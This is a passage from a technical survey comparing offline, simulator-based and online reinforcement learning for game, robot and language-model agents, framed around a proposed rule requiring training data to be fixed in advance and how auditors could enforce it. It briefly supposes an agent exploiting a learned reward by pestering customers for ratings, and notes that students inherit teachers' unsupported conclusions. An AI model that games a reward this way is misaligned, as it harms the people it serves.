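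Instructions from the researchers mattered at least as much. During the tests, the software gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions, from "mine 10 logs" to "mine diamonds". Without task inputs, the clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 per cent of episodes. The discount helps explain why the agent needs such a list. With γ at 0.997 and 20 actions a second, a reward one minute away counts for under 3 per cent of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. Dreamer 4 can therefore pursue a goal that a user sets, but people chose the intermediate goals. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

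Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, and the same agent without practice found none. If practice made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time, though that calculation doesn't cover luck between training runs. Dreamer 4's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. It made an iron pickaxe in about 290 episodes, usually with most of the hour left, but found a diamond in only one in forty of them. The result shows that an agent trained on fixed data can complete the entire sequence, though very unreliably. The agent didn't surpass its data, since the contractors' recordings include people mining diamonds.

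When Hafner and colleagues kept the action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the simulator gained 85 per cent of the benefit of full labels on one measure of accuracy and all of it on another. Most of what it learned came from video without action labels. This matters more for a rule about data than the previous finding does, because an inspector searching a committed dataset for records of agents at work might see nothing remarkable in such footage. The policy and reward model still need some labelled play.

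### A better result without imagined practice

A year later, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, reported an agent, Mirror, that obtains diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 when trained offline with action labels. If the tests are comparable, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of episodes. Mirror does not practise in imagination. One network generates video of what an expert player would do next, and another works out which action would produce that video. The difference is in how the two agents divide the same prediction:

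P(next frame, action | past) = P(next frame | past) · P(action | past, next frame)
P(next frame, action | past) = P(next frame | past, action) · P(action | past)

Mirror uses the first approach and Dreamer 4 the second. Mirror learns what to do from video of experts, and the part that needs action labels is simple.

Mirror's planner is a 14-billion-parameter video model that NVIDIA had already trained, so the comparison with Dreamer 4 doesn't isolate the effect of the method. It still suggests that fixed recordings can produce a competent agent without imagined reinforcement learning. The version of Mirror that gives the paper its title learns its actions from scratch by playing the real game, so it is not an offline method.

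### Language models as simulators

For an agent that uses websites or software, the world model can be a language model. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and the language model writes what would appear on the screen. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that this text may not show everything that changed, since deleting a file may produce no visible output.

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe DreamGym, a system of this kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logged episodes to reason about each action, predict the next page and decide whether the task had succeeded. The same model invents new practice tasks based on existing ones that the agent completes about half the time. The table gives success rates for an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, which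 has household tasks; and WebArena, which imitates real websites.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of logged episodes | 20,000 | 35.1 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then the benchmark itself | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

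On the shopping tasks, practice in the simulator nearly matched 80,000 steps of practice in the benchmark itself and far exceeded imitation. On household tasks, it did slightly worse than imitation. For WebArena, the paper's text gives success rates above 30 per cent, but no agent in its table exceeds 14.5 per cent, so the 30 per cent may be a relative improvement. A short period of live practice produced the best result on all three benchmarks.

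The zero in the table counts only the agent's own steps. The simulator had learned from records of real episodes, and only 10,000 recorded steps were enough to train an agent in it that succeeded more than half the time in WebShop. More open environments need far more data. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, those for simple closed environments stop improving at about 20,000 episodes, while those for software tools are still improving at 160,000. The survey also reports that a predicted page can look almost perfect and still omit the detail that matters, such as the product the agent was asked to buy.

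*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a single language model to simulate seven kinds of environment. It reports that agents trained in the simulator end up outperforming agents trained only in real environments, because developers can deliberately make the simulator produce rare difficulties. The paper presents simulated training as a complement to real interaction, so it isn't evidence that simulation alone is enough.

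### Two meanings of "on-policy"

Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4's third phase as "on-policy reinforcement learning inside of the world model" and, in the same sentence, as "an offline method". The training is on-policy because the current policy chooses every action in the rollouts, and offline because a model trained on logged data predicts the consequences of those actions, with no new data from the real game. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, call training in DreamGym "online" even when the agent takes no real steps.

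One of the two reasons for fixing data in advance was that a system without new trials should do roughly what its teachers did. Practice in a learned simulator weakens this reason because it supplies millions of new simulated trials. Suppose a few operators asked customers for a good rating and received slightly higher ones. The world model may learn that asking raises ratings, and the policy can then try asking twice, or at every stop, and receive a higher predicted rating each time. It could then pester customers in ways that no operator did.

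The other reason was that live training can reinforce actions because of how they change the world. Training in a learned simulator avoids this, because nothing the policy does in a simulated rollout can affect real customers or ratings. Given the same data, starting weights and random numbers, the run would produce the same agent whatever happened in the outside world during training. Like other offline reinforcement learning, this method therefore seems to meet Bengio and colleagues' condition on frozen data but not their condition on reward.

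Practice in a learned simulator doesn't remove the need for data that cover the actions an agent might take. If the data contain no ferry trips, a million simulated ones only repeat the simulator's untested prediction about the ferry. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that simulated experience adds the simulator's own gaps and errors to the usual limits of offline data.

A rule against learning from the results of one's own actions would have to specify whether predicted results count. If they do, the rule excludes Dreamer 4. If the rule only requires all outside data to exist before the run, Dreamer 4 complies, but an auditor would need a way to detect the rollouts it generates during training.

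## Language-model agents trained only on recorded work

Language-model agents search the web, edit code and operate business software. An episode is a long text that opens with an instruction. The model's reasoning, its tool calls (such as a search query or a shell command) and the tools' replies then alternate until the model finishes. The situation is the text so far, and the action is whatever the model writes next.

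These agents differ from the robots and game players in two ways. A user can give them a new goal in plain words, so the second test of goal-directedness is much easier to pass. Their training also starts from a model pretrained on an enormous body of text, so they don't have to learn English, Python or how an online shop works from the log.

### Three ways to learn from a log

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to a language model. Developers usually keep only the successful episodes and adjust the model to minimise

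− Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the logged action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the sum runs over the steps.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from the failures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a procedure with two stages. Developers had been training a reward model on people's choices between responses, and then using online reinforcement learning to maximise

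E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. The best policy is the original model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, just as it was for whole episodes in return-conditioned imitation:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

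r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and we can calculate that reward from the policy's own probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of choice puts the chance that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Fitting the model to the recorded choices then means minimising

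− log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The model's own probabilities replace the reward model, and training doesn't require the model to generate anything. For an agent, y⁺ and y⁻ can be whole episodes or single actions.

A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose β is 1, and the original model gives a good action a probability of 0.2, a bad one 0.4 and everything else 0.4. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the good action to 0.3 and the bad one to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.29. It also falls to 0.29 if the good action drops to 0.1 and the bad one to 0.067, which leaves 83 per cent of the probability on actions that nobody compared. A fixed dataset can't correct the model on those actions, as with the untried "jump" in the three-episode log.

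Developers can also imitate the whole log but give some steps more weight. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) weight every step of an episode by exp(A/β), where A is the episode's score minus the average score of the logged episodes on the same task. This method is simple, but it gives a bad step in a successful episode as much weight as the step that made it succeed. Other methods estimate each step's contribution separately.

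### A research agent without online reinforcement learning

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer obscure questions by searching the web over many steps. They wanted to avoid online reinforcement learning because it was expensive and slow. In their trial of it, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

The researchers used language models to write 66,000 questions about little-known people, places and products. Proprietary models then attempted questions on the live web, and the researchers kept 33,000 episodes that reached the right answer and passed checks for faults such as invented search results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on these episodes. The fine-tuned model then tried each task several times, and another model scored the attempts. The researchers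 paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentages of questions each agent answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | OffSeeker, with DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
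|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent outscores the other on three benchmarks. They also learned from different questions and episodes, so their scores don't isolate the effect of live training. Zhou and colleagues stress that OffSeeker's 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese browsing test, beats the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained online. But newer mid-sized agents with online training score 44.1 and 46.7 on the same test, so OffSeeker's lead holds only against the earlier ones.

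OffSeeker is another case of growing batch learning, because its preference pairs came from the model's own searches on the live web after its first round of training. Its low cost also depends partly on leaving out the tool calls used to collect data. At about 11 calls per question, the 33,000 episodes would have taken roughly 370,000 calls, made before training instead of during it.

### Preferring the expert's step to the student's

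In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) apply DPO to single steps. They first fine-tune a student model on a log of expert episodes. The student then proposes four actions for each logged situation. The software discards any that match the expert's action and, from the rest, keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. DPO then trains the student to prefer the expert's action to that one. The student proposes new actions as it improves, for up to five rounds.

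They tested the method on the retail version of τ-bench, in which an agent uses a shop's software to help simulated customers. The online baseline was GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. All methods started from the same Qwen3.5 models and used the same expert episodes. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

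| Model size | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 18.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| 4 billion | 20.4 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| 9 billion | 21.7 | 40.0 | 41.4 |

At the largest size, the difference between GRPO and Agentic-DPO is well within the variation between runs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with plain fine-tuning, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. However, GRPO can't learn from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. Chen and Yuille found that this often happened with groups of four on another benchmark, StableToolBench, so a better online baseline might have scored higher.

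DPO can move probability to unexamined actions, so Chen and Yuille keep training the model to imitate the expert during DPO. When they removed this safeguard, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench fell from 90.9 to 72.5 per cent.

Agentic-DPO is an awkward case for a rule about committed data. The expert's episodes are fixed, but the student generates the rejected actions during training, so a dataset fingerprinted beforehand can't include them. However, the software never carries out those actions, and the student gets no data about what they would have caused. A rule against any new data would therefore exclude Agentic-DPO, but a rule against an agent learning from the results of its own actions would allow it.

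The method also measures success only by agreement with the expert. If the student proposes a different action that would have worked as well or better, training still pushes it away from that action. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the student can't learn about situations that arise only from its own long-run behaviour. Agentic-DPO is therefore stronger evidence that a fixed log can produce a competent imitator than that it can produce an agent that surpasses its expert.

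### Learning from one unfiltered batch

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no expert. The researchers had Qwen3-32B explore copies of three applications (GitHub for code, Notion for notes and PostgreSQL for databases), invent tasks and attempt them. This produced about 8,500 episodes, and in most of them the model failed at the original task. The researchers kept every episode except those that ran out of steps.

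They turned failures into useful examples in much the same way as goal-conditioned learning relabels an episode with a place it happened to reach. A language model reads the tool calls and replies, without the agent's reasoning, and writes a new instruction describing what the episode actually achieved. Each step then gets the credit

wₜ = log p(I | steps up to t) − log p(I | steps before t)

where I is the new instruction and p is the probability that Qwen3-32B gives to it. A step gets a lot of credit if seeing it and the tool's reply makes the instruction much easier to guess.

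Suppose the instruction is "create a page listing overdue invoices", and its log-probability is −40 before any steps. A general search raises it to −38, a failed call lowers it to −39, and creating the page raises it to −12. These changes give credits of 2, −1 and 27. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the largest is 2, which gives weights of about 0.15, 0 and 2. It then fine-tunes the model on every step, using these weights.

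The table shows the percentage of test tasks each model completed. Rejection sampling means fine-tuning only on the episodes that a language model judged successful.

| Training | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuning on all episodes | 14.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 17.8 | 0 | 19.0 |
| AgentBrew | 21.4 | 14.2 | 23.8 |

Lyu and colleagues give AgentBrew's average as 18.2 per cent, although the three figures in their table average 19.8. Either figure is about double the original model's 9.5 per cent. The tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 28 tasks each for GitHub and Notion and 21 for PostgreSQL. On those counts, AgentBrew completed about 15 of the 77 tasks, rejection sampling 9 and the original model 7. Gemini-3 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, averaged 57.1 per cent.

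On Notion, training on the full log, including the worst episodes, worked better than training on only the best 15 per cent. The average task score, which includes partial credit, was 70.1 out of 100 with the full log and 61.7 with the best 15 per cent. A smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, also improved from 8.7 to 20.2 per cent after training on the processed log, and did better than the larger model whose behaviour it had learned from. This meets the weak form of the first test of goal-directedness.

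AgentBrew could fully comply with a rule about committed data, but its episodes record what happened when the same model acted in live software. The trained model has therefore learned from the results of its own earlier actions. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict the source of the data as well as when it was produced.

### Programming agents and their teachers

Many developers use a stronger model to produce the log, a form of distillation. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for software engineering in *SWE-Next*. They searched 3,971 Python projects for past changes that fixed at least one failing test without breaking another, and found 2,308. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini then tried to reproduce fixes, and the researchers kept about 3,700 successful episodes. Some include a failed test before the final repair, so the log also contains examples of recovering from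 mistakes.

Fine-tuning on the episodes raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model from 4.0 to 30.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.8 to 17.4 per cent. The models did not attempt any of the training tasks themselves.

Liang and colleagues tested whether better teachers explained their dataset's lead over an earlier one. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 400 episodes from each dataset, all produced by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored 8.2 per cent with their dataset and 7.8 per cent with the earlier one. They take this as evidence that their tasks are better, but the difference is only two problems out of 500. Both scores are also far below 17.4 per cent, so the number of episodes, the newer teachers or both seem to matter much more than the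 choice of tasks.

A student model trained on a teacher model's recorded episodes learns the teacher's habits along with its skill. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found that episodes kept because the final code passed its tests often contained pointless repetition and conclusions drawn before there was evidence for them. Its method uses the human developer's fix to work out which facts an agent needs to discover, then assembles short episodes in which a teacher model discovers them in a sensible order. The finished episodes don't reveal the fix in advance.

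A 32-billion-parameter student trained on these episodes scored 50.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6 per cent when trained on episodes from the same teacher that were filtered only by tests. With an equal number of episodes, the score was 42.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having more episodes, including some for problems the teacher couldn't solve unaided. The student's own work also became less repetitive and about 10 per cent shorter. When the researchers stopped checking the training episodes for unsupported conclusions, the score fell to 43.2 per cent, which they attribute to the student drawing such conclusions too. Unwanted traits might pass from teacher to student in a similar way.

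### Distilling a model that learned online

The teachers in these studies come from companies that use reinforcement learning to train their models, so the logs may contain the results of a great deal of live trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows how valuable those results can be. DeepSeek had used large-scale online reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company then improved two copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, in different ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of online reinforcement learning. The other was fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own.

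On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the copy trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts solved 47.0 per cent of the problems, and the distilled copy solved 72.6 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 55.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

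These tests covered reasoning, not tool use, but the programming studies train agents in much the same way. This training doesn't always work. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1.5 million synthetic tool-use episodes completed none of the tasks, while the original model completed 8.7 per cent. The episodes came from a wide range of software but not from the test setting, so even a very large log can have poor coverage.

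Distillation lets a developer benefit from another agent's exploration, as the theory of offline learning allows. Its success is therefore a serious problem for a rule about committed data.

### How large the gap is

A fair measurement of what live training adds would use the same starting model, tasks and amount of computing for both methods. The agent studies mostly report what happens when developers add online reinforcement learning to imitation. Zhou and colleagues collected such figures for two web agents, from their developers or from other studies:

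| Agent | Benchmark | After imitation | After online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-v2, 30 billion parameters | BrowseComp-ZH | 28.3 | 44.1 |
| WebSailor-v2 | BrowseComp | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| WebSailor-v2 | GAIA | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| DeepDive, 9 billion parameters | BrowseComp-ZH | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| DeepDive | BrowseComp | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| DeepDive | XBench-DeepSearch | 35.0 | 38.0 |

Online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 8 to 16 points but barely helped DeepDive. These comparisons leave out stronger offline methods. In Chen and Yuille's experiment, the online method GRPO improved the largest model by 18 points over imitation alone, but the offline method Agentic-DPO improved it slightly more.

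Researchers have compared online and offline training more closely in models that give a single response instead of using tools. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online methods did clearly better when both were allowed to drift equally far from the original model. The advantage remained with different loss functions and larger models, and neither poor data coverage nor low data quality could explain it alone. The models trained offline became good at telling better responses from worse ones but were less good at writing the better ones.

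In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on its own answers, varying only how often the latest version of the model supplied new ones. The original model solved about 47 per cent of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on a single batch of old answers raised this to about 54 per cent, and continual updating raised it to about 59. Updating only once every 100 training steps did just as well as continual updating. Under a rule that covers only single runs, a developer could therefore commit a new batch of data every so often and probably lose little performance.

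In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why online training should help when its reward model is trained on the same fixed human preferences that DPO uses, since sampling from the model adds no information about what people prefer. The explanation they found most support for is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn this simpler task from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that score well under the reward model. An offline method has to find a good policy directly, which takes more data.

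If that is right, part of the advantage of online training doesn't depend on feedback from the world. A developer could train a reward model on a fixed set of preferences and then train the language model against it, much as Dreamer 4 trained in a learned simulator. The other proposed cause is that a student must train on the situations its own mistakes lead to. A reward model helps less with this when an agent uses real software, because the reward model doesn't predict how the software will respond.

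### Where the skill came from

When an agent scores higher after training on a log, the skill could come from the log, from the pretrained model, or from a teacher that acquired it through its own live training. These experiments mostly can't distinguish between these sources.

Comparing a model's scores before and after training may overstate how much it learns from the log, because a model that can fix a program may still fail by writing its commands in the wrong format. In Chen and Yuille's experiments, showing a 2-billion-parameter model the same expert decisions in several formats, along with some examples of recovering from an earlier error, raised its accuracy on StableToolBench from 57.1 to 83.4 per cent without any preference training. OffSeeker's recipe reached 19.7 per cent on BrowseComp-ZH with 2,000 episodes and 24.2 per cent with all 33,000, which also suggests that the small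 log was drawing out abilities the model largely had already. But fine-tuning can damage existing skills. Training a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate a public log of tool use lowered its score on one set of unfamiliar tool tasks from 56.1 to 51.5 per cent.

Yi and Song kept the language model's weights frozen and trained only a separate controller, which chooses among seven operations such as retrieving information, checking a result and submitting an answer. On a version of τ-bench retail with their own scoring, the controller raised performance by 18.2 percentage points. It learned from its training log when to use abilities the language model already had. The test included only 20 tasks, and Yi and Song note that the controller can't directly learn strategies missing from its log.

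AgentBrew comes closest to ruling out a teacher, because the 32-billion-parameter model learned from its own episodes. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that they had already trained this model with reinforcement learning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model that OffSeeker starts from partly on the outputs of larger models. A model can therefore benefit from online training before it learns from any logged episodes, so a rule about committed data would also have to cover how the starting model was trained.

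A cleaner experiment would train a model on recordings of people at work, starting with one that had never had reinforcement learning, either directly or through training on a teacher model's outputs. Lyu and colleagues suggest applying their method to the logs of ordinary users. This would provide the recordings, but the experiment would still need a model with no prior reinforcement learning.

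## Adding live feedback after offline training

In offline-to-online fine-tuning, a developer deploys an offline-trained policy, records what happens and continues training on the new experience. If a little of this experience turns a mediocre offline policy into a strong agent, a rule requiring fixed data for one training run achieves little unless it also covers the next run. The offline phase saves the developer little training if the live phase takes about as much as starting from scratch.

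### Why performance often drops at first

Live training often makes the policy worse at first. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) traces this drop in conservative Q-learning to the algorithm's pessimism. The algorithm pushes down the values of untried actions, and when the data is narrow, the network also tends to undervalue the actions in the data. This does little harm offline, because the policy depends only on which action ranks highest. But once the agent starts acting, it receives real rewards, which are on a different scale from its estimates.

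In situation B of the three-episode log, going up is worth 10 and going down is worth 0. A pessimistic network might rank the two correctly but value "up" at only 2. If the agent then tries a new action, "sideways", and finds that it is worth 4, it switches from an action worth 10 to one worth 4, because 4 is more than its estimate for "up". It recovers only after going up again and correcting that estimate. In Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments, the policy recovered while its value estimates were moving to their true range.

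The agent's shortfall in any episode has two parts:

V* − V^π = ( V* − max Q ) + ( max Q − V^π )

Here V* is the best achievable return, V^π is what the current policy achieves, and max Q is the agent's estimate. The first bracket is large when the estimates are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. Pessimism shrinks the second bracket but enlarges the first.

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, puts a floor under the pessimism. It changes the penalty in conservative Q-learning to

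α · ( E[ max( Q(s, a), V_log(s) ) ] − E[ Q(s, a*) ] )

where a is an action chosen by the current policy, a* is the logged action, and V_log(s) is the average return that the logged agents went on to get from situation s. The penalty stops pushing an action's value down once it falls below V_log(s). At B the logged agents averaged 5, so "up" should keep a value of at least 5, and "sideways" no longer looks better. An action worth 7 could still displace it, because the floor protects only against actions that are worse than the logged average. On a broad log, the original algorithm's values were already on about the right scale, and the change made little difference.

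Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. The table gives average scores out of 100. Soft actor-critic is a standard online algorithm.

| Method | Before live training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 42 | 71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| Soft actor-critic, using both the log and live experience | – | 23 |
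| Soft actor-critic, from nothing | – | 4 |

The offline phase helped, since agents that began with random weights learned very little from the same number of live steps. But live training can also cause a lasting drop in performance. On a task of turning a pen in the hand, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 55 to 13 and was still 13 when training ended.

### Keeping the log or discarding it

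In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) left out the offline phase. Their method, RLPD, starts from random weights and acts from the beginning, but draws half of every training batch from the old log and half from new experience. It is based on soft actor-critic, which had done poorly with a log in Nakamoto and colleagues' tests. Much of the improvement came from layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that no estimate can exceed a limit set by the final layer's weights. The network can still overvalue an untried action such as "jump" up to that limit, but the agent can try the action and see how good it is.

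RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods after roughly 10,000 live steps. It solved all six standard ant mazes within 300,000 steps, less than a third as many as earlier methods used. Logged data can therefore save a lot of exploration even if nobody trains a policy on it first.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead kept the trained policy and discarded the log. Existing methods failed badly. On one kitchen task, conservative and implicit Q-learning fell to a success rate of almost zero and never recovered. Pessimism was again the cause, but in a different way. The Bellman backup for each new record uses the network's value for the next situation, which offline training had often set far too low. Each backup passes that low value to the situation before it, and without the log nothing pulls the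 estimates back up. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline.

The proposed solution, warm-start reinforcement learning, begins with 5,000 steps in which the agent acts but doesn't learn. The agent then trains on those steps and new ones, using an ordinary online algorithm without pessimism. It learned faster than earlier methods, including those that kept the whole log, or about as fast. Records from the warm-up also worked better than the same number of records from the log.

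Zhou and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of live practice, including the 11-minute warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A rival method based on RLPD had access to the same log and still failed every attempt after 50 minutes.

The training drew on more experience than those 18 minutes. The log held about 17,000 steps, which the researchers had saved from an earlier online reinforcement learning run on the same task. Collecting them at the pace of the warm-up would have taken about 37 minutes. The experiment shows that live practice can quickly finish training that began offline, though the data for the offline stage also came from live practice.

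### The Online Decision Transformer

Return-conditioned imitation has no action-value estimates to correct, so it needs a different kind of live phase. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) starts with a store of the best episodes in the log and then repeats a loop. The agent plays one episode with its target return set to twice an expert's. The software labels that episode with the return it actually obtained and replaces the oldest episode in the store with it. The network then trains on the store for 300 updates. A separate term in the objective keeps the agent's actions varied enough to discover new behavior.

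| Task | Offline only | After 200,000 live steps | Soft actor-critic from nothing, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.0 | 97.5 | 66.8 |
| Walker | 72.2 | 76.8 | 34.2 |
| Cheetah | 42.7 | 42.2 | 55.7 |
| Ant | 91.3 | 90.8 | 30.0 |
| U-shaped maze | 53.1 | 88.5 | no useful policy |

The logs for the first four tasks each held a million steps, so the live phase increased the amount of experience by a fifth. It helped a lot on the hopper and the maze and hardly at all on the cheetah and the ant. On the cheetah, an agent that started from scratch did better than one that started from the log.

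In the larger mazes, which require stitching, Nakamoto and colleagues found that the Online Decision Transformer scored 0 before live training and no more than 5 afterwards. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, report that it also performs poorly when its log contains mostly low returns. They attribute this to requesting returns far above what the agent can achieve, and they improved the results by adding a value-learning method to the live phase. Return-conditioned imitation therefore has much the same weakness during live training as it has offline.

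Live training also made the agent harder to redirect. Before live training, the hopper's return varied with the user's request over a wide range. Afterwards, almost any request produced about the same high return. The agent became better at outperforming its data, which is the first test of goal-directedness, but worse at following requests for lower returns.

### Minecraft with live practice

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger live phase with VPT, the Minecraft agent whose imitation-only version was a baseline for Dreamer 4. They first trained a clone for nine days on 720 graphics processors, using the 70,000 hours of online video that were clean enough. The clone could chop wood and made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for skilled players.

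They then gave a smaller version of the clone the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. It played about 1.3 million live episodes. An agent that began with random weights earned almost no reward from the same training. Getting one log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, and an agent that randomly chooses "attack" half the time will do that about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

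Starting from the clone, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never learned to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that the clone was so unlikely to smelt iron by chance that the reward had nothing to reinforce. They tried a clone with extra training on videos of the first minutes of the game. That agent made iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. People given the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent.

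Dreamer 4, which never practised in the real game, found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of episodes that were six times as long as VPT's. The two tests differ in other ways, and VPT's live training was aimed at this one goal, but a gap this large is good evidence that live feedback is valuable in long tasks. The extra training on early-game videos took only about two days on 16 newer processors, and without it the agent stalled at smelting instead of finding diamonds.

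The live phase also gradually released the agent from its human examples. At first, a penalty of

ρ · KL( clone, policy )

kept the policy close to the clone, so that it wouldn't forget skills such as smelting before it had a chance to use them. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. But ρ shrank by a factor of 0.9995 after each round of updates and so halved about every 1,400 rounds. Baker and colleagues did this deliberately, so that the policy could eventually maximise the reward however much its behaviour had to change. An inspector who approved the videos would therefore know how the agent's behaviour began but not how it ended up.

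### A robot that trains between deployments

Physical Intelligence (2025) added a live phase on physical robots in *π∗0.6*. The company first used offline reinforcement learning to train a general model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. For each new task, the company then deployed the model and recorded its attempts, along with corrections from people who stepped in when the model went wrong. A value network estimated how much better or worse each action was than expected. The model learned to imitate the actions with that estimate as an extra input, much as a Decision Transformer uses the return.

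The resulting robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed work and roughly halved its failures. Besides learning by trial and error, the robot learns from human corrections, which show it how to recover from its own mistakes. The theory of imitation predicts that such data is especially valuable.

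*Physical AI* describes this style of training as a cycle of collecting a batch of data, updating the policy offline and checking the result on the robot. The policy's weights don't change while the robot works.

### Counting the rounds

Such a sequence is growing-batch learning, and a simple count shows how close it can come to online learning. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 trips a year. To reach its best performance it needs a series of discoveries, such as a short cut, then a quicker way of handling the gate at the end of it. It can make each discovery only after training on the previous one. On any trip, it has a 1 in 500 chance of making the next. If a year is divided into R rounds, with training only between rounds, the expected number of discoveries is

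R · ( 1 − (1 − 1/500)^(10,000/R) )

because each round can add at most one.

| Training takes place | Trips per round | Expected discoveries in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Monthly | 833 | 9.7 |
| Weekly | 192 | 16.6 |
| Daily | 27 | 19.5 |
| After every trip | 1 | 20.0 |

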